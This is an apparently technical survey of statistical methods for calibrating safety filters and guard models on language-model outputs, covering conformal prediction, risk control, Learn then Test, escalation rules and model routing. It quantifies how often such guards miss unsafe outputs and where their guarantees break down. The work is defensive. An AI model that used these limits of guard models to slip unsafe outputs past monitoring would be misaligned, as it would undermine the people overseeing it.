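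Imagine a second world that is identical except that every output in this small region is unsafe. The calibration set would almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the filter would still release well over 5% of the outputs in the region. Those would all be misses, which breaks the guarantee. The filter therefore cannot release more than 5% of outputs in this region in the first world either. The same reasoning applies to nearly every prompt, so the filter has to block at least 95% of outputs even if all of them are safe.

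A filter can achieve a miss rate of 5% on every prompt without reading the prompt or the output, by blocking 95% of outputs at random. By Vovk's theorem, no method that guarantees this rate for every prompt can block fewer safe outputs. When the task is to predict a number instead of a category, Lei and Wasserman show that the prediction interval has to be infinitely wide.

Because text is discrete, every prompt that people send has a positive probability of recurring, so strictly speaking the theorem exempts it. But the exemption helps only with common prompts. If a prompt has probability p, then n calibration examples include a copy of it with probability at most np, and the same argument shows that the filter must block at least 1 − α − np of the outputs. For a one-in-a-million prompt, 2,000 examples and α = 0.05, this bound is still 94.8%. A prompt that recurs often enough to yield dozens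 of unsafe outputs can have its own threshold.

Another option is to drop the first premise. Lei and Wasserman assume that the distribution changes smoothly from one input to the next, and under this assumption their method's coverage for each input approaches the target as the sample grows. This result gives no bound for the sample an operator actually has, and the operator would need a similarity measure under which neighbouring prompts carry similar risks.

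### Asking for less

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) tried relaxing the second premise. They asked for an error rate of at most 5% in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of cases, rather than a guarantee for every prompt. A crude way to get this is to lower the overall error rate to 0.5%. Even if all the errors fall in one such group, its error rate is then at most 5%.

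They prove that, when predicting numbers, no distribution-free method can do substantially better than this crude one. For a safety filter, covering every group that makes up at least 1% of unsafe outputs would take an overall target of 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 unsafe examples and probably a very low threshold.

The difficulty comes from covering every possible group, including groups that nobody would think of. Barber and colleagues therefore consider limited collections of groups, such as all sets of cases that lie within some distance of a given point. They measure the richness of a collection by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that its groups can divide up in every possible way. If the VC dimension is more than about twice the number of examples, the crude method is again essentially the best available. Useful predictions are possible if the VC dimension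 is much smaller than the number of examples in the smallest group, apart from a logarithmic factor.

The condition is hard to meet for text. Language models commonly represent a text as a list of around 1,000 numbers, and neighbourhoods in 1,000 dimensions have a VC dimension of 1,001. For neighbourhoods that contain at least 10% of cases, Barber and colleagues' positive result would need millions of calibration examples, even ignoring constants. Groups defined by a list of 20 topics and languages are far simpler than these neighbourhoods.

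### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

An operator can see a prompt's topic or language before deciding anything, so each topic or language can have its own threshold. But Mondrian calibration requires groups that do not overlap, and a Spanish question about medicine belongs to two. Barber and colleagues' solution, applied to a filter, is to compute a threshold for every group and use the strictest one among the prompt's groups. This is simple when there are few groups, but it can block more than necessary.

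Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a less wasteful method. They start from the fact that an exact guarantee for every prompt is equivalent to a long list of averages. In terms of a filter calibrated on unsafe outputs, let M be 1 if the filter releases an unsafe output and 0 if it blocks it. The miss rate is α for every prompt X exactly when

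E[f(X)(M − α)] = 0 for every function f.

The expectation is over unsafe outputs. The equation cannot hold for every function f, so Gibbs and colleagues require it only for a chosen class of functions. If the class contains only constants, the result is the usual marginal guarantee. If f equals 1 for Spanish prompts and 0 for all others, the equation fixes the miss rate for Spanish prompts at α. Other functions can represent changes in traffic, such as the share of medical questions doubling.

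In their method, the threshold is a function of the prompt. When that function is based on groups, each group has a coefficient, and the threshold for a Spanish medical question is the sum of the coefficients for Spanish and medicine. Quantile regression chooses the coefficients by minimising a total loss. An unsafe output with score s and threshold t adds α(s − t) to the loss if it scores above the threshold and (1 − α)(t − s) if it scores below. The filter adds each new output to the calibration set as if it were unsafe, refits the coefficients and releases the output only if it scores below the refitted threshold for its prompt. Gibbs and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for the refitting.

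The proof uses the fact that, at the minimum of the total loss, the slope with respect to each coefficient is zero. Raising the coefficient for Spanish raises the threshold for every Spanish example. This increases the loss at rate 1 − α for each example below its threshold and reduces it at rate α for each example above. The slope is therefore zero when a share α of the Spanish examples lies below the threshold, ignoring any exactly on it. The fit includes the new output on the same terms as the other examples, so by exchangeability its chance of lying below the threshold is also α.

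Some examples do lie exactly on the threshold, and the filter blocks those. The miss rate in a group is therefore at most α and, if the scores have no ties, at least

α − d / ((n + 1)q),

where d is the number of groups, n the number of calibration examples and q the group's share of unsafe outputs. With 20 groups, 20,000 examples and a 5% target, the miss rate in a group with a 10% share is between 4% and 5%. With 2,000 examples, the formula allows any rate from zero to 5%, so the filter could be blocking far more than it needs to. Randomising the decision makes the rate exactly α, but has the same drawbacks as breaking ties at random.

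*Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) studies plain quantile regression on held-out data as the natural way to get approximate coverage within groups. This method saves computation by leaving the new output out of the fit, but in Gibbs and colleagues' simulations its coverage fell noticeably short of the target when there were only 10 or 20 examples for each coefficient.

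The impossibility result reappears if the operator asks for so much that the regression has more coefficients than calibration examples. The regression can then fit every score exactly, so every new output lies on its own threshold and the filter blocks it. Gibbs and colleagues can still handle very rich classes by penalising complicated thresholds. This makes the guarantee approximate, but their method also estimates the coverage it achieves under each shift. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage* (2025) treats full coverage for each input as infeasible by this route and instead uses a single variable that indicates where standard conformal prediction is likely to cover too much or too little.

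All these guarantees apply only to groups listed before calibration. If the operator did not separate hateful statements with slurs from those without, the miss rate for statements without slurs has no bound of its own.

### A test on factual claims

The main test of group guarantees on language model text concerns false statements, not harmful ones. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) split each response into claims and delete those with a confidence score below a threshold. Here a high score means a claim is probably true.

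For one experiment, Cherian and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo for short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o split the biographies into claims, and a language model, rather than people, labeled each claim by checking it against passages from Wikipedia. The confidence scores were fairly weak, and they counted a biography as a failure only if more than three false claims remained after filtering.

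They divided the biographies into five groups by how many views each person's page had in January 2023, from over a million to under 100. They then compared a single threshold with group-conditional calibration in 200 random splits, each with 5,890 calibration and 2,500 test biographies. With the single threshold, the error rate depended on how well known the person was. Group-conditional calibration kept the error rate near the target in all five groups by deleting fewer claims about famous people and more about obscure ones.

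This is good evidence that averages hide differences between topics in generated text, and that calibrating by group removes them. It is weaker evidence for the new method, because the five groups do not overlap and calibrating each one separately would have given the same guarantee. The least-viewed group made up 1.5% of the data, or about 88 calibration biographies, which is close to the point where separate thresholds become erratic. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with two topics, inventions and landmarks. A single threshold and an adaptive one both met the target overall, but only the adaptive one came close to it within each topic.

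Another experiment by Cherian and colleagues shows how much text a filter may have to remove to meet a strict guarantee. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered questions from several medical collections, and the filter had to remove every unsupported claim with 90% probability. With a simple confidence score, it kept only 24% of the claims on average. A learned combination of four scores raised this to 39%.

Cherian and colleagues set a different guarantee level for each prompt, chosen to keep at least 70% of the claims. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The guaranteed probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched how often the filtered answers were free of errors.

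The mathematics also covers other losses, provided that deleting more text never increases the loss and deleting everything reduces it to zero. Cherian and colleagues mention toxic content as a possible use but tested only factual errors. For a safety filter, relaxing the guarantee wherever it would delete too much seems a bad idea, because the guarantee would be weakest on the prompts where the filter's scores are least reliable. Operators can instead set a strict target for dangerous topics and a looser one elsewhere, as long as they fix the rule before calibrating.

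## Bounding the rate of harm among released outputs

A filter with a guaranteed miss rate can still release a lot of harmful text, because the harm rate among released outputs also depends on how common unsafe outputs are and how many safe ones the filter blocks. For example, if a filter misses 5% of unsafe outputs and blocks 2% of safe ones, nearly 5% of the outputs it releases are unsafe during an attack in which half of all outputs are unsafe.

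Operators often care most about the harm rate among released outputs. This rate is harder to bound than the miss rate, because the threshold changes both the number of unsafe outputs released and the total number released. The share of all traffic that is both unsafe and released is easier to bound, because the threshold affects it only through the number of unsafe outputs released.

### Conformal risk control

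*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended conformal prediction from right-or-wrong errors to other losses. A loss is a number that measures how bad a decision was. The method keeps the expected loss on a new item at or below α if the loss has an upper limit and never increases when the filter becomes stricter.

For a safety filter, the simplest loss is 1 if the filter releases an unsafe output and 0 otherwise. Its average is the share of all outputs that are both unsafe and released. The operator labels a random sample of n outputs, safe and unsafe alike, and chooses the highest threshold for which

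(unsafe calibration outputs released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The "+ 1" in the numerator counts the new output as if it were unsafe and released. With a calibration set of 10,000 labelled outputs and a target of 0.1%, the filter can release at most nine unsafe outputs from that set. If the operator calibrates on unsafe outputs only, the same formula gives the conformal threshold for the miss rate.

The proof uses a second threshold, t′, chosen with knowledge of the new output and its label. It is the highest threshold at which at most a share α of all n + 1 outputs is unsafe and released. The order of the outputs has no effect on t′, so by exchangeability the new output is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The probability that it is unsafe and released under t′ is therefore at most α. The real threshold cannot be higher than t′, because the rule for choosing it counts the new output as unsafe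 and released. A lower threshold never releases an unsafe output that a higher one would block, so the bound also holds for the real threshold.

The method keeps the expected loss close to the limit α. When the loss is unlikely to jump at any particular threshold, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1). Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed. With 1,000 calibration images, the share averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

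The loss can also be graded, so that a recipe for a nerve agent counts more than an insult. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses a graded loss to decide when a helpful model should defer to a more cautious "guardian" model. The helpful model shortlists answers, and the loss is the difference between the highest guardian score among all available answers and the highest on the shortlist.

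If a filter is guaranteed to release most outputs, a bound on the share of all outputs that are both unsafe and released also bounds the harm rate among released outputs. For example, if at most 0.1% of all outputs are both unsafe and released, and the filter always releases at least 90% of outputs, then the harm rate among released outputs is at most 0.1% / 0.9, or about 0.11%.

### Why a stricter filter can have a higher harm rate

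Suppose one unsafe output looks so harmless that it gets the lowest score of all. The next 999 outputs are safe, and unsafe ones become common after that. Releasing the lowest 1,000 outputs gives a harm rate of 0.1%, but a stricter threshold that releases only the lowest ten gives a harm rate of 10%.

This breaks the last step of the proof, because a threshold below t′ may now be worse than t′. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for some losses that rise and fall, the method's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target.

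*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) expresses this kind of rate as an average loss, which makes the difficulty easier to see. For a filter, a released output has a loss of 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and a blocked or escalated output has a loss of α. The average loss is at most α exactly when the harm rate among released outputs is at most α. Loosening the threshold raises the loss from α to 1 for each newly released unsafe output and lowers it from α to 0 for each newly released safe one, so the average can rise or fall.

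The 2022 paper has a general fix, which replaces each loss with its highest value at the current threshold or any stricter one. The fix is useless here because a strict enough threshold withholds any given output, so no replaced loss is below α. Their average is then at least α, the "+ 1" raises it above α, and the filter has to withhold everything.

Angelopoulos instead measures how much the result changes when one example is removed from the calibration set, and lowers the allowed error rate by that amount. In a test on ImageNet photographs with 1,000 calibration images, the classifier could abstain, and the target was 90% accuracy on the images it labeled. The estimated correction was 0.6 percentage points, and without it accuracy fell just short of 90%. That correction is small next to an allowed error rate of 10%, but one of the same size would be six times a safety target of 0.1%. The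 estimate comes from resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos leaves a proof of its validity to future work.

A more general bound in the same paper needs no such estimate, but it is loose. With 10,000 independent examples and 100 candidate thresholds, it allows the expected loss to exceed the target by about 2.5 percentage points. The method in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also needs a calibration set that is large relative to the number of thresholds.

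### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the problem by testing thresholds one at a time. The operator presumes that a threshold is bad, meaning that its harm rate exceeds α, and accepts it only if the calibration data would be very surprising in that case. For a safety filter the procedure is:

1. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at any calibration labels.
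2. At the first threshold, count the calibration outputs that the filter releases, r, and the unsafe ones among them, k.
3. Calculate the probability of finding k or fewer unsafe outputs among r if the harm rate were exactly α. This is a binomial probability, so the calculation is exact.
4. If the probability is at most δ, certify the threshold and move to the next one. Otherwise stop, and use the last threshold certified.

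Step 4 is the same as checking that the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, the standard exact confidence limit for a proportion, is at most α.

The procedure tests thresholds in order and stops at the first failure, so it can select a bad threshold only if it certifies the first bad one on the list. This happens with probability at most δ. The filter's harm rate is therefore at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of how many thresholds are on the list or how the harm rate varies between them. But the binomial calculation requires the calibration outputs to be independent draws from one distribution.

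Testing thresholds in a fixed order takes much less data. An operator who tested 100 thresholds in no particular order could divide δ by 100 to account for the extra chances that a threshold passes by luck. Certifying a harm rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence would then take 7,598 released examples, all of them safe, compared with 2,995 when the order is fixed.

The strictest thresholds release too few outputs to pass the test, so the list has to start further down. In an ImageNet experiment with a target error rate of 15%, *Learn then Test* leaves out thresholds at which the classifier labels fewer than 25 calibration images. For a target of 0.1%, the list has to start at a threshold that releases nearly 3,000 outputs. The operator can find a suitable starting threshold by counting scores in a separate sample of unlabelled traffic. They can also start from several thresholds, dividing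 δ among them, in case one fails.

Searching from the loosest threshold toward the strictest loses the guarantee. In *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin and Bauer (2026) use the Clopper–Pearson limit to decide which questions a cheap model may answer in place of an expensive one. They start at the loosest threshold and take the first one that passes. They defend this by showing that the failure rate fell at over 99% of the steps up to the chosen threshold. But even if it fell at every step, the search could test several thresholds that are slightly too loose, and any of them could pass by chance. They mention the stricter search as an alternative.

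In a test on school maths problems with a target failure rate of 30%, the certified threshold gave a failure rate of 28.0% among questions sent to the cheap model, and a threshold tuned on validation data gave 31.7%. However, the tuned threshold sent 60% of the questions to the cheap model, and the certified one sent only 37%. These figures come from a single split of the data.

Learn then Test can handle several requirements at once. For example, an operator could certify a threshold only if it passes one test for a harm rate of 0.1% and another for a false alarm rate of 5%. The method can also certify choices other than thresholds. Kang and colleagues certify sets of generation settings for a language model, although they measure risk with the guard model itself. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies the instructions given to a language model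 acting as a guard. Its search writes each new prompt based on how earlier ones did on the calibration set, so the list of candidates is not fixed in advance. To keep the guarantee, the paper's method restricts what the search can learn from that set.

### What confidence costs

Conformal risk control bounds the average risk over calibration sets, whereas Learn then Test bounds, with a stated level of confidence, the risk of the filter in use. The confidence guarantee requires a stricter threshold. For example, either method can bound the share of traffic that is both unsafe and released. With 10,000 independent labelled outputs and a target of 0.1%, the filter can release up to nine unsafe calibration outputs under the average guarantee, but only four under a guarantee with 95% confidence.

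In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used the same scores to set two thresholds, one with an average guarantee and one with a high-confidence guarantee. They bounded the false alarm rate, not the harm rate among released outputs. Both thresholds kept to their targets on maths problems, harmful single exchanges and red-team conversations, in which people try to draw out harmful replies. On the maths problems, the threshold with the average guarantee caught more wrong answers. They suggest the high-confidence version when a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough calibration examples.

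For the harm rate among released outputs, the number of examples required follows from the binomial calculation. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no unsafe output among r released ones would be 0.999^r. This drops below 5% at r = 2,995. An operator who has already found some unsafe outputs needs more examples:

| Unsafe outputs found among those released | Released examples needed for 1% at 95% confidence | Released examples needed for 0.1% at 95% confidence |
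|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

Bounding the miss rate at 0.1% with this confidence also takes 2,995 examples, but they must all be unsafe. The bound on harm among released outputs uses examples that the filter would release, and an operator can label a few thousand of those from ordinary traffic.

The minimum sample is enough only if the filter's true harm rate is far below the target. If the rate is 0.05%, half the target, a sample of 2,995 released examples has only a 22% chance of containing no unsafe output. The test would need about 19,000 examples for such a filter to pass four times out of five.

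### The withholding floor

More labels cannot help if the target requires withholding more than the operator can accept. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a simple lower limit. Let μ be the base harm rate, the share of outputs that are unsafe before filtering, and let w be the share of outputs that the filter withholds. If the filter meets its target, the unsafe outputs it releases make up at most α(1 − w) of all traffic. The unsafe ones it withholds make up at most w. Together they account for all the unsafe outputs, so

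μ ≤ α(1 − w) + w, and therefore w ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

If 5% of all outputs are unsafe and the target is 1% among released outputs, any filter must withhold at least 4.04% of outputs. Tightening the target to 0.1% raises this minimum only to 4.9%, because the 1% target already requires withholding most of the unsafe outputs. If the base rate of unsafe outputs is below the target, the filter can release everything.

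Kotte calls the algebra elementary and presents it as a check to run before any calibration. An operator can estimate μ from a labelled sample and find out whether the target is feasible. The floor applies regardless of how good the scores are or how large the calibration set is.

A filter can withhold as little as the floor only if every output it withholds is unsafe, but real guards also withhold safe ones. The best-balanced guard that Wu and colleagues tested missed 10.6% of unsafe responses and flagged 14.8% of safe ones. If it had the same error rates on traffic with a base rate of 5%, the harm rate among released outputs would be about 0.65%, which meets a 1% target. But it would withhold 18.5% of outputs, over four times the floor. A looser threshold might meet the target while withholding fewer outputs.

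Uddin and Bauer give a condition for how well the scores must separate good items from bad ones. For a filter, it requires the share of safe outputs released, divided by the share of unsafe outputs released, to be at least μ(1 − α) / ((1 − μ)α), where μ is the base rate of unsafe outputs and α is the target rate among released outputs. For a base rate of 5% and a target of 1%, this ratio is 5.2, so a filter that blocks 2% of safe outputs can miss up to about 19% of unsafe ones. Tightening the target to 0.1% barely changes the floor, but it raises the ratio to 53, and the same filter must then miss less than 2% of unsafe outputs.

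Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target error rate, with targets of 5% to 20% and 90% confidence. The tasks were extracting names and structured data from text, answering questions and classifying, so the errors were wrong answers, not harmful ones. Every method tested thresholds from strictest to loosest and stopped at the first failure, but the methods used different confidence bounds. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how much the errors vary, certified 51 combinations. An empirical Bernstein bound, which accounts for the variance, certified 72. A method based on betting against the hypothesis that the error rate is above the target certified 80, or 11%. None of the certified combinations exceeded its target on the test data.

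Those low numbers mostly reflect how often the models were wrong. The average base error rate was between 33% and 80% on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, a structured data extraction task, it was 3%, and the models could meet the targets without withholding anything. Safety filters usually face a base rate much lower than 33%, but operators also want targets much lower than 5%.

The choice of bound matters more at those low targets. By Kotte's formulas, certifying a harm rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence with no errors observed would take about 1.8 million released examples with Hoeffding's inequality and about 8,600 with the Bernstein bound. The exact binomial calculation, which applies whenever each output is either safe or unsafe, needs 2,995.

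### Selecting outputs in batches

Some systems can decide on many outputs together, such as when a company screens a day's worth of generated product descriptions. Conformal selection, which Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès introduced, bounds the false discovery rate for such a batch, which is the expected share of bad items among those accepted. The share counts as zero when the method accepts nothing.

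Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, apply conformal selection to the outputs of language models. In terms of a safety filter, the calibration set is a random sample of n labelled outputs, and each new output gets the p-value

p = (1 + unsafe calibration outputs with scores at or below the new one) / (n + 1).

The method applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to test many hypotheses at once, to the p-values of the m new outputs. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, then releases the k outputs with the smallest p-values. Multiplying the k-th smallest p-value by m gives a slightly cautious estimate of how many unsafe outputs the filter would release from the batch, and dividing by k turns this into an estimated harm rate. The procedure releases as many outputs as it can while keeping this estimate at or below α.

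For example, with 10,000 calibration outputs, a batch of 1,000 and a target harm rate of 1%, the filter can release 900 of the batch only if its threshold releases at most 89 unsafe calibration outputs. The same threshold would release about 9,000 calibration outputs in total, so the estimated harm rate is just under 1%.

The guarantee holds only on average across batches, so if the procedure releases nothing from nine batches in ten, the harm rate in the tenth can be ten times the target. When a filter decides on one output at a time, as a chatbot's must, each batch contains a single output. The false discovery rate is then the probability that the output is both unsafe and released, and the procedure reduces to conformal risk control. Learn then Test is therefore a better choice for a chatbot operator who wants to bound the harm rate among released outputs.

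Gui and colleagues tested their method on 8,000 trivia questions. An answer counted as good if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. They trained a simple classifier to predict which answers were good, from features such as the similarity between 20 answers to the same question. They then selected answers from batches of 500, repeating the experiment 500 times. The false discovery rate stayed within its target throughout, but it did not when they relied on the language model's own stated confidence instead.

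At a target of 5%, the method accepted about half of the good answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, which got roughly a quarter of the questions wrong. It therefore withheld about 60% of all answers, while a perfect filter could have met the target by withholding 21%. It accepted almost nothing from OPT-13B, which got about half of its answers wrong. In a second test, on computer-written chest X-ray reports, the method again met its targets but accepted a smaller share of the good reports. A few hundred labelled examples were enough in both tests, but the targets were far looser than a safety filter would need.

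### Limiting the worst outputs

A low average loss can hide a few extremely harmful outputs. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the average loss over the worst cases, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With toxicity scored from 0 to 1, the CVaR at level 0.9 is the average score over the worst 10% of prompts.

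Their method samples many responses to each calibration prompt and keeps those that an automatic scorer rates below a threshold. It then records the highest toxicity score that people gave to any kept response. Raising the threshold can only add responses, so neither this worst score nor its conditional value at risk (CVaR) across prompts can fall. The method chooses the highest threshold at which a 95% upper confidence limit on the CVaR is still within the target. In use, the system generates responses until one scores below the threshold. A refusal has a toxicity of zero, so a system that sometimes refuses can meet the target partly by refusing more often.

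Chen and colleagues took 10,000 prompts designed to elicit toxic text and generated 40 responses to each with LLaMA 2 7B. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing, with CVaR targets from 0.15 to 0.35. All three versions of the method kept the CVaR within its target. The system had to generate fewer responses when the automated scorer agreed more closely with the "human" scores.

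The ratings of these responses, however, came from an existing toxicity classifier, Detoxify, rather than from people. Versions of Detoxify retrained on skewed data served as the automatic scorer. The experiment therefore tests the statistics but not how well the method works with real human judgments.

The most efficient version relies on a normal approximation, so its guarantee is exact only in the limit of a very large calibration set. The guarantees of the other two hold for any number of calibration prompts but are more conservative, especially in the extreme tail. One of these versions uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in an estimated distribution. With 6,000 calibration prompts, the inequality provides no information about the worst 1.75% of prompts, so the method has to assign them the highest possible score. These prompts make up 17.5% of the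 worst 10%, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the upper bound on the CVaR is at least about 0.175, even if every calibration response is harmless.

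## Rules for releasing, blocking or escalating an output

A natural way to choose which outputs a filter should escalate is to use the prediction set, which lists the categories still possible for each output.

| Prediction set | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" only | {safe} | release |
| Unsafe categories only | {violence, privacy} | block |
| "Safe" and at least one unsafe category | {safe, violence} | escalate |
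| Empty | { } | escalate |

The filter can block an output whose prediction set is {violence, privacy} without determining which category is right, since both are unsafe. A set containing both safe and unsafe categories means the output could plausibly be either. An empty set means the output fits every category poorly, perhaps because it resembles little in the calibration data. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) calls the mixed case ambiguity rejection and the empty case novelty rejection.

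Some guards for AI agents offer similar choices. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) replaces the usual binary verdict with execute, ask or refuse. *MAS-Guard* (2026), built for groups of agents, can allow an action, allow it with corrective feedback, pause for the user's approval, or block it. If its guards return different decisions, the most restrictive one applies.

### Errors among the outputs the filter decides alone

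The coverage guarantee applies to all outputs together, so a filter with 90% coverage can be wrong on more than 10% of the outputs it decides alone, which are those whose prediction set holds one category. Suppose 80% of the sets hold one category and the rest hold several. If the larger sets always include the right category, all the errors fall on the one-category sets, and 10% / 80% = 12.5% of those are wrong. If only 20% of the sets held one category, half of them could be wrong.

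Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues work out the exact rate for two labels, such as safe and unsafe. An empty set is always an error and a set with both labels never is. If the overall error rate is exactly α, then

error rate among one-label sets = (α − share of empty sets) / (share of one-label sets).

With two categories and a 10% target error rate, if 4% of sets are empty and 80% contain one label, the error rate among the one-label sets is (10% − 4%) / 80% = 7.5%. With more than two categories, this formula gives an upper limit, because some of the larger sets can also miss the right category.

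An operator can estimate this rate without new labels by counting sets. If 10,000 outputs with a 5% target produce 100 empty sets and 8,000 one-label sets, the estimate is (500 − 100) / 8,000, or 5%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found this estimate noisy at large α. With one fixed calibration set, the overall error rate can also exceed α, which they say earlier papers on one-label sets did not account for.

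Raising α does not always reduce the number of escalations. At first it shrinks two-label sets to one label, but eventually it empties the one-label sets. In one experiment on 1,055 chemicals, at most about 40% of the sets held one label at any α, so the classifier had to reject at least about 60% of cases. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) designs the score so that more sets hold a single label at the same coverage. That should reduce escalations, but with many categories it could also shift errors from sets that a person would have checked to sets that the filter acts on alone.

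For a safety filter, the error rate among one-category sets is still too coarse, because it mixes released unsafe outputs with blocked safe ones.

### One threshold for each kind of mistake

Category-conditional coverage limits the filter's error rate in each category. The filter releases a violent output only if its prediction set is {safe}, which leaves out the true category. If the sets for violent outputs contain "violence" at least 95% of the time, the filter releases at most 5% of them. Similarly, 99% coverage for safe outputs means that the filter blocks at most 1% of them. The actual rates may be lower. For example, a violent output with the set {privacy} counts as a coverage error, but the filter still blocks it.

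With a single harm score, the rule comes down to two thresholds:

- The operator sets a release threshold from unsafe calibration outputs, so that at most 5%, say, of unsafe outputs score below it.
- The operator sets a block threshold from safe calibration outputs, so that at most 1%, say, of safe outputs score above it.

If the release threshold is lower than the blocking threshold, the filter escalates every output that scores between them. Both bounds hold at once because each applies to a different class of outputs.

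The block threshold limits only the share of safe outputs that the filter blocks outright. Safe outputs that it escalates also count towards the false alarm rate, and their number depends on how much the safe and unsafe scores overlap. For illustration, suppose both kinds of score follow normal curves with the same spread. The table shows the results for the 5% and 1% targets as the curves move apart.

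| Distance between the averages, in standard deviations | Chance that an unsafe output outscores a safe one | Safe outputs escalated | Unsafe outputs escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 73% | 86% |
| 2 | 92% | 35% | 58% |
| 3 | 98% | 8% | 20% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the release threshold is slightly above the block threshold, so the prediction sets for scores between them are empty. Any single threshold in that range meets both targets, so the operator can stop escalating or choose stricter targets.

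Even a good guard can create a lot of work for reviewers. With a distance of three standard deviations and 1% of outputs unsafe, the filter escalates 7.9% of all traffic, and only about one in 39 escalated outputs is unsafe. Blocking 5% of safe outputs instead of 1% would cut the queue to 3.8% of traffic. Real guards can do much worse. Aegis-Guard-D catches only 34% of harmful responses when it flags 1% of safe ones, so a filter built on it must escalate at least 61% of harmful responses to meet the original two targets.

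### Switching between a helpful model and a cautious one

An operator may prefer to escalate to a second model, since people are slow and expensive. In Conformal Arbitrage, Overman and Bayati calibrate the switch from a helpful "primary" model to the more cautious "guardian". Both score a fixed list of candidate answers. The primary model's shortlist contains every answer that it scores within λ of its favourite. The loss for a prompt is

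L(λ) = (highest guardian score among all answers) − (highest guardian score on the shortlist).

The method then works as follows:

1. Compute the loss on n calibration prompts for each value of λ.
2. Choose the smallest λ for which (total loss + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α.
3. For a new prompt, return the primary model's favourite if it is the only answer on the shortlist.
4. Otherwise, let the guardian choose from the shortlist.

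Increasing λ can only lengthen the shortlist, so it never raises the loss, and conformal risk control therefore applies. Overman and Bayati also prove that, under some smoothness conditions, no other rule based on the gap between the primary model's top two scores can be noticeably more useful at the same risk.

The test of helpfulness against harmlessness used 3,552 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset in which people compared two replies to each prompt. It included only prompts where the more helpful reply was not the safer one. The dataset grades the severity of harm from 0 to 3. The table shows how much higher the chosen reply's grade was than the milder reply's, averaged over 30 random splits with 500 calibration prompts each.

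| Policy | Average excess severity | More helpful reply chosen | Prompts sent to the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model alone | 0.676 | 51.9% | 0% |
| α = 0.60 | 0.571 | 47.5% | 19.0% |
| α = 0.30 | 0.245 | 32.5% | 71.7% |
| α = 0.10 | 0.080 | 21.4% | 91.8% |
| Guardian alone | 0 | 15.6% | 100% |

Average severity stayed within its limit at every target, but the method chose the more helpful reply only slightly more often than random routing would. At α = 0.30, it chose the more helpful reply 32.5% of the time. Sending prompts to the guardian at random, just often enough to reach the same severity, would do so about 29% of the time. The small gain may be partly due to the primary model's scores, which identified the more helpful of two replies only 52% of the time.

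The guardian in this test was a rule that used human severity labels to pick the milder reply, so it could not be wrong. With a real guard model as guardian, the guarantee would apply to the guard's scores. If the guard gave a dangerous answer a high safety score, releasing that answer would add nothing to the loss.

The shortlist can also exclude the best answer before the guardian sees it. In a second test, on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, the primary model was GPT-4.1 nano and the guardian was GPT-4.1. At α = 0.25, letting the guardian choose from all the answers instead of only the shortlist raised accuracy from 62.1% to 68.7%. For safety, it would make sense to put a refusal on every shortlist, so that the guardian never has to choose a harmful answer. Overman and Bayati tested only tasks with a fixed list of answers, and they note that free text would need its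 own loss function.

### Routers that choose which model answers

Conformal Arbitrage runs the primary model on every prompt. The router by Uddin and Bauer uses only a text embedding of the question to predict whether a cheap model will be good enough. This saves the cost of running the cheap model on questions that go to the expensive one, but it would be a serious limitation for a safety filter because the router doesn't examine the answer.

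The "safety guarantees" in the paper's title concern whether answers are adequate, not whether they are harmful. Sending a question to the cheap model counts as unsafe only if the cheap model gets it wrong and the expensive model gets it right. It counts as safe if both models get the question wrong, and would also count as safe if both replied to a prompt with instructions for making a poison.

Their results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, show that a guarantee can be easy to meet. The models were Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4, which cost about 24 times as much per question. With a target failure rate of 20%, the router sent 90% of the questions to Mixtral, cut the cost by 87% and had a failure rate of 19.1% on those questions. Sending every question to Mixtral would have given a failure rate of 21.6%, so the router only had to avoid a few failures to meet the target. Users probably saw wrong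 answers more than 19.1% of the time, since questions that both models got wrong don't count as failures.

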